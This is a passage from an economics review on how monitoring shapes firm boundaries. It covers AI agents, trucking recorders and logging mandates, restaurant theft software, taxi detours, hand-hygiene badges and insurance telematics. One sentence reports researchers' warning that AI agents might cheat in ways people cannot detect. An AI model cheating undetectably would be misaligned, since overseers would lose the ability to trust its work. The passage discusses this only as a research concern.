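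Responsibility can also keep work inside a company. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) argues that companies will keep control of work when checking it is expensive or when they can't pass responsibility to someone else. The coffee company might contract out pump replacements but keep the electrical safety sign-off, even if an AI could split the job neatly between two businesses. The paper gives illustrations from fields such as auditing and law, but no data. If companies started buying sign-offs from outside as readily as they buy routine data extraction, that would count against the theory.

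### AI agents as buyers, sellers and staff

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could do the contracting and the work as well as the monitoring. Following Coase, Shahidi and colleagues expect cheaper searching, negotiating and enforcement to significantly shift what companies make themselves and what they buy. They don't predict whether companies will make more or buy more, and they offer no formal model.

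Their argument assumes that agents do these tasks well and act faithfully for their users, and that the savings last once everyone has an agent. In their example, cheap customized cover letters can flood employers and make screening more expensive. If agents took over contracting in an industry and companies still made and bought the same things as before, that would be evidence against their argument. But the prediction is hard to refute, because it fits both companies growing and companies shrinking.

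Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask why one big firm doesn't produce everything. They observe that economists' usual explanations rest on human limits. People communicate slowly, and most would rather work less. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and if developers can build them not to shirk, companies won't need to monitor them for it.

Hadfield and Koh describe two main ways AI agents could make companies larger. First, an agent's work produces data that can improve the agent, and the company can copy the improvement to all its other agents, so the company's costs may fall as it grows. Second, skills learned in one industry may carry over to another. They cite a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialists into one with a few very large companies. They add that a large company doesn't necessarily have market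 power, and that market power doesn't necessarily harm consumers.

The assumption that agents won't shirk gives no reason by itself to prefer one big company to many small ones, because a supplier's agents wouldn't shirk either. The case for concentration depends more on costs continuing to fall as a company grows. Hadfield and Koh also doubt that anyone can be sure what an agent is trying to achieve, and warn that agents might cheat in ways people can't detect. The prediction of concentration would look weak if companies that rely on agents kept spending heavily on checking them, or if those companies' costs stopped falling at a modest size.

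### The case for smaller companies

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect small specialists to replace large integrated companies in some industries. In their design, a customer tells an AI interface what she wants. A shared protocol (a standard set of rules for exchanging requests) then sends the work to competing specialist agents and checks the results. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

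The protocol saves money because suppliers don't need a separate connection to each other. If each of 100 suppliers had to connect to every other, they would need 4,950 connections, but with a shared protocol they need only 100. The more important question is how much it costs to check a task that several suppliers worked on. For a task with k suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek write this cost as

bk^γ + dqk².

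The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's part. If the same tests work for many suppliers, the exponent γ is below 1 and this cost grows more slowly than the number of suppliers. The second term is the cost of making sure the parts fit together. Here q can stand for the chance that someone has to reconcile every supplier's work with every other supplier's, and b and d set the prices of the two kinds of checking.

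If b and d are each $1 and γ is 0.5, checking a task split among four suppliers costs $2 when their parts never need reconciling, and checking one split among 16 costs $4. If there is a 10 percent chance that the parts need reconciling, the average cost rises from $3.60 with four suppliers to $29.60 with 16. Splitting up the work then becomes expensive, and a single company may do it better.

Klein and Wieczorek accept that cheap monitoring can also help large companies. In a model Williamson published in 1967, each layer of management passes on only part of what top managers intended. If each layer passes on 90 percent, 59 percent remains after five layers. If AI raises the share to 98 percent per layer, 90 percent remains, and the company can grow larger.

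They expect this effect to dominate where knowledge changes slowly, as in logistics and manufacturing. In law, medicine and software, they expect specialists to have the advantage because specialists can spread the cost of keeping up to date across many clients. Even in those fields, a few very large companies might run the protocols, and these companies could become gatekeepers if they controlled prices or access.

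Klein and Wieczorek assume that γ is below 1 instead of deriving it, and they haven't tested the theory on data about company sizes. They predict that adding a supplier will cost about the same however many there already are, and that the coordination cost per task will stay roughly level as the number of suppliers grows. They say that a steep rise in that cost, or steady growth of integrated companies in fields where knowledge changes fast, would count against the theory.

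### When AI replaces a worker who watches others

Workers often monitor each other, and a company can lose this monitoring when it replaces one of them with AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose members work one after another. Each can see whether the previous person made an effort, but the employer sees only whether the project succeeded.

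Suppose a project with three workers is certain to succeed if they all make an effort, and each one who shirks halves the chance of success. Effort costs each worker $100, and the employer pays them only if the project succeeds. The cheapest pay scheme makes each worker willing to make an effort only if the previous one did. If the first worker shirks, the other two do as well, and the chance of success drops to 12.5 percent. The first worker therefore needs little extra pay to keep working. The last worker needs the most because no one else's effort depends on his.

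Now the employer can use AI for one position, also at a cost of $100. The AI always makes an effort, even after someone else has shirked, and the workers can't tell whether it is there. The table applies Cheng and colleagues' formulas to this example.

| Who does the work | First worker's pay | Middle worker's pay | Last worker's pay | Employer's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | $114 | $133 | $200 | $448 |
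| AI always replaces the middle worker | $200 | – | $200 | $500 |
| AI always replaces the last worker | $133 | $200 | – | $433 |
| AI replaces the first worker 45% of the time and the last 55% | $133 | $163 | $200 | $427 |

Replacing the middle worker with AI makes the team more expensive than having no AI. The first worker knows that if she shirks, the AI will carry on and the last worker will see nothing wrong, so the employer has to pay the first worker much more. The employer does best by never replacing the middle worker and varying which of the other two to replace. The first and middle workers' pay then rises, while the last worker earns the same per project but works on fewer than half of the projects.

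This result depends on the AI continuing to work when other people shirk. Cheng and colleagues find that the employer would prefer an AI that could shirk too, because that would preserve the threat that keeps the others working. They also find that the employer does worse if workers can tell which colleagues are AI. It would count against the model if companies most often replaced the people in the middle of such workflows and did not have to raise anyone else's pay.

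In this example, an AI monitor could be worth much more to the employer than an AI worker. If the monitor could prove each person's effort, the employer could pay all three exactly $100, saving $148 before the cost of the monitor, all of it from the workers' rents. The AI worker saves only $21.

### AI in the boardroom

A company's owners also need someone to monitor its managers. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, study a board that advises the chief executive and can fire her. If she asks the board for help with a difficult deal, the deal is more likely to succeed, but the board learns that she couldn't handle it alone. Owners who want her to ask may choose directors who are less willing to fire her.

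A private AI adviser gives an executive a source of help besides her board. In one of Ferreira and Li's numerical examples, the board's help pays off 60 percent of the time, and without AI the owners choose a board with a 50 percent chance of being willing to fire her. If AI can solve 20 percent of the problems she can't, that chance falls to 28 percent under their formula. Her first bonus also falls by a sixth, because her job is safer. She ends up no better off, and the company is worth less because it keeps weak executives more often.

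If AI improves the chief executive's own skills instead, the company gains value overall, although the board still becomes friendlier and her pay still falls.

The result holds only while the board's advice is better than the AI's. Once the AI's advice is better, the chief executive stops asking the board and the trade-off disappears, which may happen soon if models keep improving. Until then, Ferreira and Li expect boards to be less independent, dismissals to be rarer and incentive pay to be lower where chief executives use AI more. The opposite pattern would be evidence against their theory, but only if researchers could separate the chief executive's use of AI from AI's effects on the rest of the company.

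The board could also use AI to discover problems itself. In the model this changes nothing, because the chief executive's pay and the friendly board already give her enough reason to disclose them. AI would help if it let the board prove that she had withheld something and tie her pay to that proof. Ferreira and Li rule this out because they think strategic decisions are too complex to specify in a contract. An AI monitor that overcame that problem would let owners choose a tougher board without discouraging her from asking for help.

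## What on-board computers did to American trucking

In the late 1980s, American trucking companies began to install computers that recorded how their drivers drove. Until then, a company knew when a truck arrived but little about what the driver had done on the way. The spread of these computers is the closest test so far of whether better monitoring moves the firm boundary, the line between what a company does with its own employees and assets and what it buys from others.

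### Why drivers owned their trucks

Suppose a driver has to deliver a load 500 miles away by evening. At a steady 55 miles per hour, the trip takes about nine hours. At 70 it takes about seven, which leaves two hours to rest or visit a friend, and the load still arrives on time. But fast driving burns more fuel and wears out the truck. If the company owns the truck, it pays for the damage, and without a record of the truck's speed it can't tell the two trips apart. (Minibus owners in Kenya have a similar problem with the drivers they hire.)

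In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, Baker and Hubbard (2004) argue that one solution was to use owner-operators instead of company drivers. Owner-operators own their trucks, so they pay for any damage, like the repair contractor with her own van. Drivers can save more time by speeding on long trips, so owner-operators should be most common on long hauls. In 1987, they drove 21 percent of the trucks that mostly worked more than 200 miles from base, but only 8 percent of those that stayed within 50 miles.

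Driver ownership had a drawback on the return trip. A truck that has delivered furniture to Denver earns nothing if it drives back empty, so the company's dispatcher looks for a return load. Dispatchers usually can't arrange one until around the time the truck arrives, because they can't predict which customers will need a truck. A company driver who dislikes the load can quit, but then has to find another way home, while an owner-operator can refuse it and drive off in the truck. The industry calls this right to refuse a load "no forced dispatch".

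The dispatcher therefore has to bargain with owner-operators, who may spend time looking for other loads to strengthen their position. A dispatcher may also not bother to arrange an urgent pickup that the driver could refuse. Baker and Hubbard found no arrangements in the industry that let the driver keep the truck's resale value while the company decided where the truck went. Under such an arrangement, the company would be tempted to choose hauls that were hard on the engine, because the driver would bear the loss in resale value. As property-rights theory predicts, the choice of owner depended on whether careless driving or bargaining caused greater losses.

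### Fewer owner-operators

The simplest on-board computer was the trip recorder, which cost about $500 in 1992. It recorded speed, braking, fuel use and when the engine was running. The driver handed over the data on a floppy disk or cartridge at the end of the trip. The recorder gave companies another way to encourage careful driving, but it did not reduce the bargaining over return loads. Baker and Hubbard therefore expected companies to switch to their own trucks and drivers.

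They tested this with Census Bureau surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. Almost no truck had an on-board computer in 1987, but about one in five had one by 1992. Over the same five years, the share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6 to 10.1 percent. On hauls of more than 200 miles, it fell from 21.1 to 13.9 percent.

These figures alone don't show that the computers caused the fall. In 1992, a truck with a computer was about 11 percentage points more likely to have a company driver than one without. But a company has more reason to put a computer in a truck whose driver doesn't own it, so this gap could exist even if no owner-operator had lost any work.

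Baker and Hubbard therefore sorted the trucks into narrow groups, such as trucks based in California that carried food long distances in refrigerated trailers. They checked whether the owner-operator share fell most in the groups that adopted the most computers. This method, called first-difference estimation, compares changes within each group, which removes the effect of lasting differences between groups. By this estimate, raising adoption from zero to 20 percent cut the owner-operator share by 8 percent, slightly more than a quarter of its total fall of about 30 percent. On long hauls, the same rise cut the share by 15 percent.

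Companies didn't adopt the computers at random, though. If return loads became easier to find in one part of the market, companies there might hire more drivers of their own and also buy more computers, without either causing the other. To deal with this, Baker and Hubbard counted only the differences in adoption that the type of cargo could predict, which is called an instrumental-variable estimate. Adoption depended partly on cargo because insurers and customers wanted records for dangerous goods such as petroleum, for example. If two trucks cover the same route with the same kind of trailer, the type of cargo shouldn't otherwise affect how ownership changes over time. By this estimate, the computers caused a fall of 2.3 percentage points, about half of the total. The estimate would be misleading if something else had changed for particular cargoes, such as insurers starting to prefer company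 drivers for chemicals.

Another result fits the theory. The computers had a larger effect where return loads were common than for livestock, logging, grain and dump trailers, which usually come back empty. However, this pattern may depend on how the trailers are classified. The abstract of the 2000 version of *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* reports a larger effect for specialized trailers, and the trailers that come back empty are mostly specialized.

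Long-haul trucks with trip recorders also went further on a gallon, and the gain was 0.16 miles per gallon larger for company drivers than for owner-operators. The recorder's data can help mechanics maintain a truck whoever owns it, so the extra gain for company drivers probably came from better driving. Baker and Hubbard calculate that this extra gain saved $620 a year on a truck that traveled 100,000 miles, with fuel at $1 a gallon. A $500 recorder therefore paid for itself in under a year, even before counting savings on repairs.

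### How strong is this evidence?

The main estimate uses only 426 of the 3,676 groups. Its formula depends on the ratio of company drivers to owner-operators, so it works only for groups that had both kinds of driver in both years. These groups contain over 30 percent of the trucks, but owner-operators were nearly twice as common in them as in the full set.

Baker and Hubbard also tried a simpler, linear method that can include every group, and the effect almost disappeared. By that estimate, 20 percent adoption would have lowered the owner-operator share by half a percentage point, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Even for the 426 groups, the linear estimate for all distances combined was no larger than its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate typically varies by chance.

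Baker and Hubbard have a reasonable explanation for the near-zero result. Nearly half of the groups had no owner-operators in either year, so the computers couldn't have reduced the number, and including these groups pulls the average toward zero. They also tried keeping all 3,676 groups but moving the figures for small ones toward the average for hauls of similar length. This produced a 13 percent fall in the owner-operator share with 20 percent adoption. On short hauls, however, some estimates had the opposite sign, which they attribute to a bias from grouping trucks together. The direction of the effect on long hauls is more convincing than any estimate of its size.

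The surveys collected data on trucks, not on companies or wages. Baker and Hubbard conclude that the computers led to larger firms because companies gave less work to independent drivers, but they couldn't measure any company's size. They also couldn't tell whether former owner-operators earned more or less as employees.

### When computers favored outside carriers

A supermarket chain can carry food in its own trucks or pay a trucking company to do it. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, studied this choice with surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997, and found that it depended on the kind of on-board computer in the truck.

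Supermarkets often want drivers to unload and sort the goods as well as drive. A driver who does this can handle up to 40,000 pounds of cargo a day. Drivers may unload slowly and then speed to the next stop. Trip recorders made this easier to detect by showing how long each stop took. Businesses that want this service tend to use their own trucks, partly because they can ask a driver to wait without negotiating with another company. Trip recorders made those fleets easier to manage.

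A more expensive kind of computer also sent the truck's location to the dispatcher and let the driver and dispatcher exchange messages. Before this, a driver outside radio range typically had to find a telephone every three or four hours. Knowing where every truck was helped dispatchers find loads for trucks that would soon be empty. Outside carriers gained more from this than shippers' own fleets because they served many customers and their profits depended on keeping trucks full.

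The table uses Baker and Hubbard's first-difference estimates to show what would happen if 20 percent of trucks got each device.

| Device | Price in 1992 | What the company learned | Share of trucks in shippers' own fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip recorder | About $500 | How the driver drove, after the trip | Up about 2 percentage points |
| Location and messaging system | $3,000 to $4,000, or about $150 a month to lease | The same, plus the truck's location during the trip | Down about 1 percentage point |

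The trip recorder's effect appeared mainly in hauls of food and mixed cargo, where it is useful for drivers to help unload. Baker and Hubbard found no sign of it for goods such as lumber and building materials, which drivers rarely unload. This supports their explanation, because a general trend toward private fleets would probably have affected lumber as well. However, their instrumental-variable estimates were too imprecise to separate the effects of the two kinds of information.

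The share of trucks in shippers' own fleets rose from 50 percent in 1987 to 55 percent in 1992, then fell to 52 percent in 1997. By the simpler estimates, the two devices' effects on this share roughly canceled out in the first period. In the second period, when companies were mostly buying location systems, the computers account for about one percentage point of the three-point fall. Baker and Hubbard conclude that the technology pushed the size of trucking firms in both directions.

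Most of the productivity gain came from coordination. *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (Hubbard 2003) estimates that trucks with location systems covered 13 percent more miles with cargo during the time they were in use. About a quarter of trucks had one in 1997, so the systems raised the industry's use of its trucks by about 3 percent, worth roughly $16 billion a year. Trip recorders alone raised miles with cargo by only about 2 percent.

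These figures come from comparing trucks in the same year, and companies may have put the systems in their busiest trucks. Hubbard tried to correct for this with data on truck age and weeks of use. He also found that grouping trucks, as the two ownership studies did, made the trip recorder's effect on loaded miles look about ten times as large. This is a reason to be cautious about grouped data, although in the 2004 ownership study, grouped and individual trucks gave similar results for medium and long hauls in 1992.

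An AI system that only checks whether drivers follow instructions is more like a trip recorder, while one that also finds them loads is more like a location system. A company that buys both at once could end up employing more or fewer drivers.

### The government requires a recorder

Trucking companies bought the first on-board computers because they expected to benefit, but the next large increase in monitoring came from the government. Federal rules have limited truckers' hours since the 1930s, and most drivers may now drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working window. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. As Levinson recounts in *'Data Driven' Review*, Congress decided in 2012 to require an electronic logging device connected to the engine, without changing the limits. The Department of Transportation expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes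 and save 26 lives a year.

Enforcement of the logging-device mandate began on December 18, 2017, and became stricter in April 2018. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, studied the effects using data on four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The study compared eight of these carriers, as a control group, with smaller carriers, most of which had waited to install the devices.

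Carriers with a single truck committed 43 percent fewer hours violations after the mandate, according to the university's summary, *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. But their unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose 26 percent, and small carriers' crashes didn't fall. Long-distance drivers usually earn more when they cover more miles, so a driver who can no longer work an extra hour has a reason to drive faster. Like the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, drivers improved on the measured task, keeping to the hours limits, at the expense of an unmeasured one, driving safely.

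*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an article the researchers wrote for the trade magazine MHL News, gives the raw numbers. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional hours violation in 10.6 percent of inspections of independent owner-operators. The rate fell to 8 percent in the first months and 6 percent under strict enforcement, then leveled off. The researchers suspect that some drivers kept breaking the rules because roadside inspections are rare. Meanwhile, unsafe-driving violations by owner-operators rose from 248 to 356 a week, and their crashes rose by 11.6 percent.

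Some of that increase could have come from a busier freight market, since rising demand gives drivers more reason to hurry. Scott and colleagues tried to adjust for this with data on freight spending and the number of registered carriers. But eight large companies are an imperfect comparison for thousands of people with one truck each, and the data end less than nine months after the mandate began. The evidence that the mandate failed to reduce crashes in that period is stronger than the evidence that it increased them.

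The mandate may also have had little potential to save lives. *Can we Estimate Truck Accident Risk from Telemetric Data using Machine Learning?* (2020) reports that the regulator attributes 5.5 percent of fatal truck crashes to driver fatigue. Even if the logging devices had prevented all of those crashes, a 6 percent increase in other fatal truck crashes would have cancelled the gain.

Later data show that drivers continued to comply with the hours limits. Land Line's *ELDs increased compliance, but what about safety?* (2023) cites a report to Congress in which only 0.77 percent of driver inspections in December 2021 found an hours violation. It remains unclear whether the roads are safer. According to FreightWaves' *DOT: 'Confounding factors' hindering safety analysis of ELD mandate*, the Department of Transportation says that confounding factors make this hard to judge. The share of drivers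 with speeding violations rose from 4.45 percent in 2018 to 5.07 percent through 2023.

Strict enforcement also removed some useful flexibility. When prices were high, drivers used to work beyond the legal limits, which gave the market extra capacity. The University of Arkansas' *Has the ELD Mandate Affected Trucking Prices* describes research suggesting that the devices made this much harder. A regulator that can suddenly enforce an old rule in full may need to reconsider it, because whoever set the limit may have expected drivers to exceed it sometimes.

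### Independent drivers join larger carriers

The logging-device mandate changed firm boundaries differently from the trip recorder. *Property Rights Restrictions and Self-Employed Workers* (Holzhacker, Loch and colleagues, 2025) compared self-employed drivers who had to install a device with those who were exempt because their engines dated from before 2000. Drivers with the device worked less, left the industry more often and were more likely to become subcontractors.

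In a 2025 interview on Michigan State University's Broad Matters podcast (*Property Rights and Regulations*), Holzhacker said the mandate made drivers 10 to 20 percent more likely to leave. Those who became subcontractors kept their trucks but let a larger carrier find their loads and plan their schedules. Independent drivers had relied on last-minute hauls across the country, and being independent was worth less once they could no longer take the ones that required bending the rules on hours.

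Between 1987 and 1992, companies replaced owner-operators with company trucks and employees. After 2017, larger carriers took over more of the planning while drivers still owned their trucks, so a count of truck ownership alone would not show this second change.

The exempt drivers may differ from the others, since someone with an engine that old may work closer to home or be nearer retirement. Drivers who badly wanted to avoid the device could also have bought old trucks, which would have put some of the most determined rule-breakers in the control group. The study counts drivers as having left when they disappear from government records, so it can't show whether they found better jobs.

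The mandate also made subcontractors easier to supervise. Miller et al. examined inspections from 2013 to 2023 and found that hours violations fell more at carriers that used subcontracted owner-operators, especially large carriers. A carrier that can rely on subcontractors to keep to the legal hours has less reason to replace them with employees.

The law may have the opposite effect. American courts often treat workers as employees if a company controls how they do their work, and MHL News' *ELDs May Endanger Independent Contractor Status* describes a legal argument that the logging devices give carriers that kind of control. A carrier that closely monitors its subcontractors could therefore become responsible for them as employees.

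Large carriers and independent drivers still disagree about the mandate. The American Trucking Associations asked the Trump administration to keep it, while the owner-operators' association argued that it costs more than it is worth, according to FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours*. Many large carriers already had the devices, so most of the new costs fell on their smaller competitors.

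### What drivers objected to

Karen Levy, a Cornell professor who studied truckers for her book *Data Driven*, found that many drivers took electronic logging devices as a sign that nobody trusted them to tell the truth or to know when they were too tired to drive. She told Truckers News (*New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*) that many of them saw low pay and long waits at loading docks as the industry's real problems. A driver who waits four hours for a warehouse to load the truck loses four hours of the legal working day, and the device makes it harder to work late and hide it. Levy's interviews can't show how common each complaint was, but they help explain why drivers might respond to the device by speeding.

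In *Labor Under Many Eyes*, an essay published by the LPE Project, Levy also argues that the mandate gave employers and other businesses a foundation for their own monitoring. The government required only a device that records hours, but companies sell such devices with many other functions. Levy compares this to a law requiring everyone to carry a phone that makes calls. Almost any phone people bought would also have a camera and track their location. Once a carrier has paid for the hardware and installed it in every truck, collecting more data costs much less.

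Recorder mandates matter for predictions about AI because a mandate for one narrow purpose can spread monitoring that companies wouldn't have paid for otherwise. Suppose a recorder costs a carrier $500 a year per truck and the software that analyzes its data costs another $50. A carrier that values the analysis at $100 wouldn't buy both, but it would buy the software if the law already required the recorder.

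### AI dashcams

Many carriers now also use AI dashboard cameras that can detect a driver looking at a phone or following another vehicle too closely. The cameras cover much of the unsafe driving that the logging devices missed, so they could stop drivers from taking risks to make up lost time. They don't change the pay system or the waiting that give drivers a reason to hurry.

There is little independent evidence on whether these cameras prevent crashes. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell them, and the carriers that buy cameras may be the ones already trying hardest to improve safety. Many carriers also start coaching their drivers when they install the cameras. A fall in alerts doesn't prove that driving has become safer, because drivers may have learned what sets off the camera.

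Crashes are rare, so a good test of cameras has to be very large. Suppose 5 percent of trucks crash each year and a camera prevents one crash in ten. Researchers would need to follow about 28,000 trucks with cameras and 28,000 without them for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. Few carriers have that many trucks. The camera would still save society about $740 per truck each year, based on the regulator's estimate that the average truck crash costs society $148,279.

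The cameras will probably affect truck ownership less than the first recorders did. Carriers already have data on speed and braking, so a camera adds relatively little to what they know about how a driver treats the truck.

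## Before-and-after studies in restaurants, taxis, hospitals and car insurance

The trucking studies are mostly about who owns the truck and who employs the driver. The four studies below are about how restaurant servers, taxi drivers, hospital staff and car owners behave differently when someone can check what they do. None of them assigned monitoring at random, so each needed a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without it.

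### Restaurant servers steal less and sell more

When a customer pays cash for a soda, a server can pocket the money by leaving the bill open and moving the soda to the bill of a new table that has also ordered one. People in the industry call this the wagon wheel scam. Servers can also cancel an item, or mark it as free, after the customer has paid for it.

NCR, formerly National Cash Register, sells software called Restaurant Guard that looks for these patterns in sales records and sends managers a weekly report. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied its introduction at 392 restaurants in five American chains between 2010 and 2012. NCR's installation team worked to its own schedule, so a restaurant's installation date had little to do with how much its staff stole. The researchers could therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change at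 restaurants that had just received the software with the change at those still waiting for it. NCR also ran the software on older records, which let the researchers count earlier thefts that managers had never seen.

Detected theft fell by $24 a week per restaurant, or 22 percent. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7 percent. Drinks, which have high profit margins, accounted for $927 of the increase. If the restaurants had the thin margins typical of the industry, the extra drink sales alone would have raised their operating profit by at least 36 percent. The average tip also rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 14.8 percent.

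Most of this came from the same people behaving differently. Servers with a record of theft became more likely to leave. Firing apparently wasn't the reason, since they were no more likely to leave in the two weeks after a report named them. Most managers were reluctant to fire anyone, because training new servers is expensive and they would have had to replace so many. The other servers worked about 2.25 more hours a week.

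Revenue rose by more than a hundred times the $24 fall in detected theft. This may be partly because the software flags only the most blatant cases, to avoid accusing honest staff. Undetected theft could have fallen by far more than $24, and the restaurant would then record sales that servers used to pocket. Servers who could no longer steal may also have tried to earn the money back in tips, by selling more drinks and giving better service. One of the researchers gave this explanation in a radio interview with KCCU (2013), and added that staff may have felt that managers were paying more attention in general. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, monitoring one task draws effort away from others that the employer values. Here it would draw effort away from stealing and towards sales and service, which tips already rewarded.

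Lost theft income seems too small to explain the increase in sales by itself. At a tip rate of 14.8 percent, servers could replace $24 by selling about $160 more. The actual increase would have brought them about $440 a week in extra tips, so replacing lost income could explain it only if they had been stealing many times more than the software detected. The 2015 version of *Cleaning House* considers four explanations, including fairness and a general sense of being watched. Joe writes in *Week 11*, a summary for a Temple University class, that the published tests cast significant doubt on the idea that servers redirected their effort to replace lost income. The general sense of being watched fits the results best, although the researchers couldn't test it directly.

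When the chains installed the software, they also began ranking servers weekly by productivity, which could have raised sales without any theft monitoring. But bartenders, who weren't ranked, also sold more. As another check, Pierce and colleagues reran the analysis 60 times with random false installation dates. The false dates rarely produced a statistically significant effect, and never one as large as the real dates did.

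Two other doubts are harder to resolve. The only measure of theft is the software's own alerts, so the study would miss servers who switched to taking food home. The analysis of how long the effects lasted also covers only three months, during which theft fell further but the gain in revenue shrank somewhat.

### Taxi detours and easy complaints

A visitor to New York can't easily tell whether a taxi driver is taking a direct route to the airport. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2021), in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, matched taxi and Uber trips that had the same start, destination and time, so the best route was the same for both. Taxi drivers' detours lengthened airport trips by about 7 percent, and by more when the passengers weren't local. The trips also took more time, so the drivers weren't choosing longer routes to get there faster. Drivers who didn't know the way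 would presumably get lost with local passengers too, although locals can give directions.

On a 15-mile trip, 7 percent is about a mile. If a mile costs $3, few passengers would go to much trouble to get it back. Uber makes complaining much easier. According to VoxEU's *How digital platforms reduce moral hazard*, Uber adjusts the fare on one in every 170 trips, while passengers complain about only one New York taxi trip in 6,356. Passengers also rate 73.5 percent of UberX trips in the city. The researchers could measure taxi detours only because taxi trips left records too, so a record evidently wasn't enough to prevent them, and passengers also need an easy way to use it.

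Uber drivers also took detours, and were more likely to do so on airport routes when surge pricing, which raises fares at busy times, was high. If an extra mile brings in $6 instead of $3 and the expected penalty stays the same, a driver has twice as much to gain from cheating. A penalty that normally deters detours may therefore be too small when prices jump.

Uber differs from taxis in its route tracking, ratings, complaint system and fares, and the study can't fully separate their effects. It also looked at drivers who switched from taxis to Uber, which helps rule out the possibility that Uber simply attracts more honest people, but those drivers experienced all these differences at once. *Are Ride-Hailing Platforms Keeping Their Drivers Honest?* (Relihan, 2018) identifies Dowlatabadi as a policy economist at Uber, which had an interest in the result.

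### Hand-washing improves, then slips

Hospital staff often clean their hands less than half as many times as they should. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,200 caregivers in 71 units at 42 hospitals for up to three and a half years. The caregivers wore radio badges that recorded each time they used a sanitizer dispenser.

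UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that staff used the dispensers an average of 28.4 times a day per bed in the 17 days before the badges went live, and 46 times at launch. Workers without badges didn't change their habits, so a general hygiene campaign is an unlikely explanation. Use kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. After three years it was back to the level of the first month, still far above the level before the badges. The researchers calculated that the decline would take ten years to cancel the gain.

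The badges worked as well in the third year as in the first, so something else must have changed. Caregivers may have learned that nothing happened to people with poor records. In the deterrence formula, the stake would then have shrunk while the detection rate stayed the same. Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* reports the researchers' advice that managers can't "monitor and forget". AI can make the monitoring cheaper, but managers still have to spend time acting on the reports.

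Workload may also limit what monitoring can do. In an earlier study of 35 hospitals, the same team found that caregivers washed their hands on 43 percent of the occasions that called for it at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35 percent at the end. A nurse can have up to 100 such occasions in a shift, which would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. A badge gives the nurse a reason to spend that time on handwashing but doesn't remove any other work. The badges also helped most in units that already had better compliance, so a hospital can't count on them to bring its worst units up to standard.

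Staats and colleagues reported at a 2015 conference on nine hospital units where monitoring of individuals ended but the dispensers kept counting how often people used them. Hand-washing fell lower than it had been before the badges arrived. The researchers suggest that the badges had crowded out caregivers' own motivation, so little of it remained once the badges were gone. If so, a hospital that tries monitoring and gives it up could end up worse off than one that never tried. But the sample is small, and hospitals didn't choose the units at random. The managers who dropped the badges might have been those who had lost interest in hand hygiene, and hand-washing might have declined in their units anyway.

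Monitoring people only some of the time might make its effects fade more slowly. The Becker's ASC article *How much does an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system affect compliance?* describes a study that switched on a monitoring system for four-week periods about six months apart. Staff participation rose at the start of each period and then declined.

### Safer driving or safer drivers?

Real drivers are less willing to be monitored than the car renters in Varian's example, who would all have accepted a speed recorder in return for a lower fee. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a large American insurer that offered new customers a discount if they plugged a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and hard braking, and it beeped at behavior that would hurt the driver's score. The data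 cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. Only about 10 to 20 percent of eligible drivers completed the program.

Drivers who accept monitoring might have fewer accidents because they drive more carefully while monitored, or because careful drivers are more likely to volunteer. To separate these effects, Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, and subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same time. Claims were 23 percent lower during the monitored period. Drivers used the device for an average of only 142 days in that period, so Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full six months of monitoring would reduce claims by about 30 percent.

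In the first six months, monitored drivers filed 0.014 fewer claims each than otherwise similar unmonitored drivers. More careful driving accounts for about 0.009 of that difference (64 percent), and the rest comes from safer drivers choosing to take part. Drivers' monitoring scores also predicted accidents after the monitoring device was removed. In that later period, the best-scoring fifth of drivers had 60 percent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the worst-scoring fifth had 40 percent more.

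The 30 percent figure probably overstates what would happen if every driver had to take part, because people who know they can't change how they drive have less reason to volunteer. About 27 percent of those who started dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period when the insurer told them what discount to expect and they could quit without a penalty. Because only new customers could join, the study has no record of their claims before monitoring. It uses unmonitored drivers to estimate how claims would have changed over time without monitoring. The two groups did follow similar trends in later periods, when nobody was monitored.

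Claims rose again after the device was removed, and Jin and Vasserman found no clear evidence that monitoring had taught people to drive better. The insurer used the device mainly to identify safer drivers, and the discount continued after monitoring stopped. To keep the accident rate down, the insurer would probably have had to keep monitoring.

### When refusing counts against you

If careful drivers can prove that they are careful, an insurer can draw conclusions about those who don't. Suppose three drivers cost an insurer $400, $520 and $640 a year in claims. If the insurer can't tell them apart and only covers its costs, it charges each of them $520. It then offers monitoring and charges volunteers what they each cost. The careful driver accepts and pays $400. The other two cost $580 on average, so drivers who refuse monitoring are now charged $580.

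The middle driver can now save $60 by accepting too. If she does, the insurer knows that the only driver left is the risky one, who has to pay $640. Economists call this unraveling. How far it goes depends on how much people dislike being monitored.

| Situation | Careful driver pays | Middle driver pays | Risky driver pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring available | $520 | $520 | $520 |
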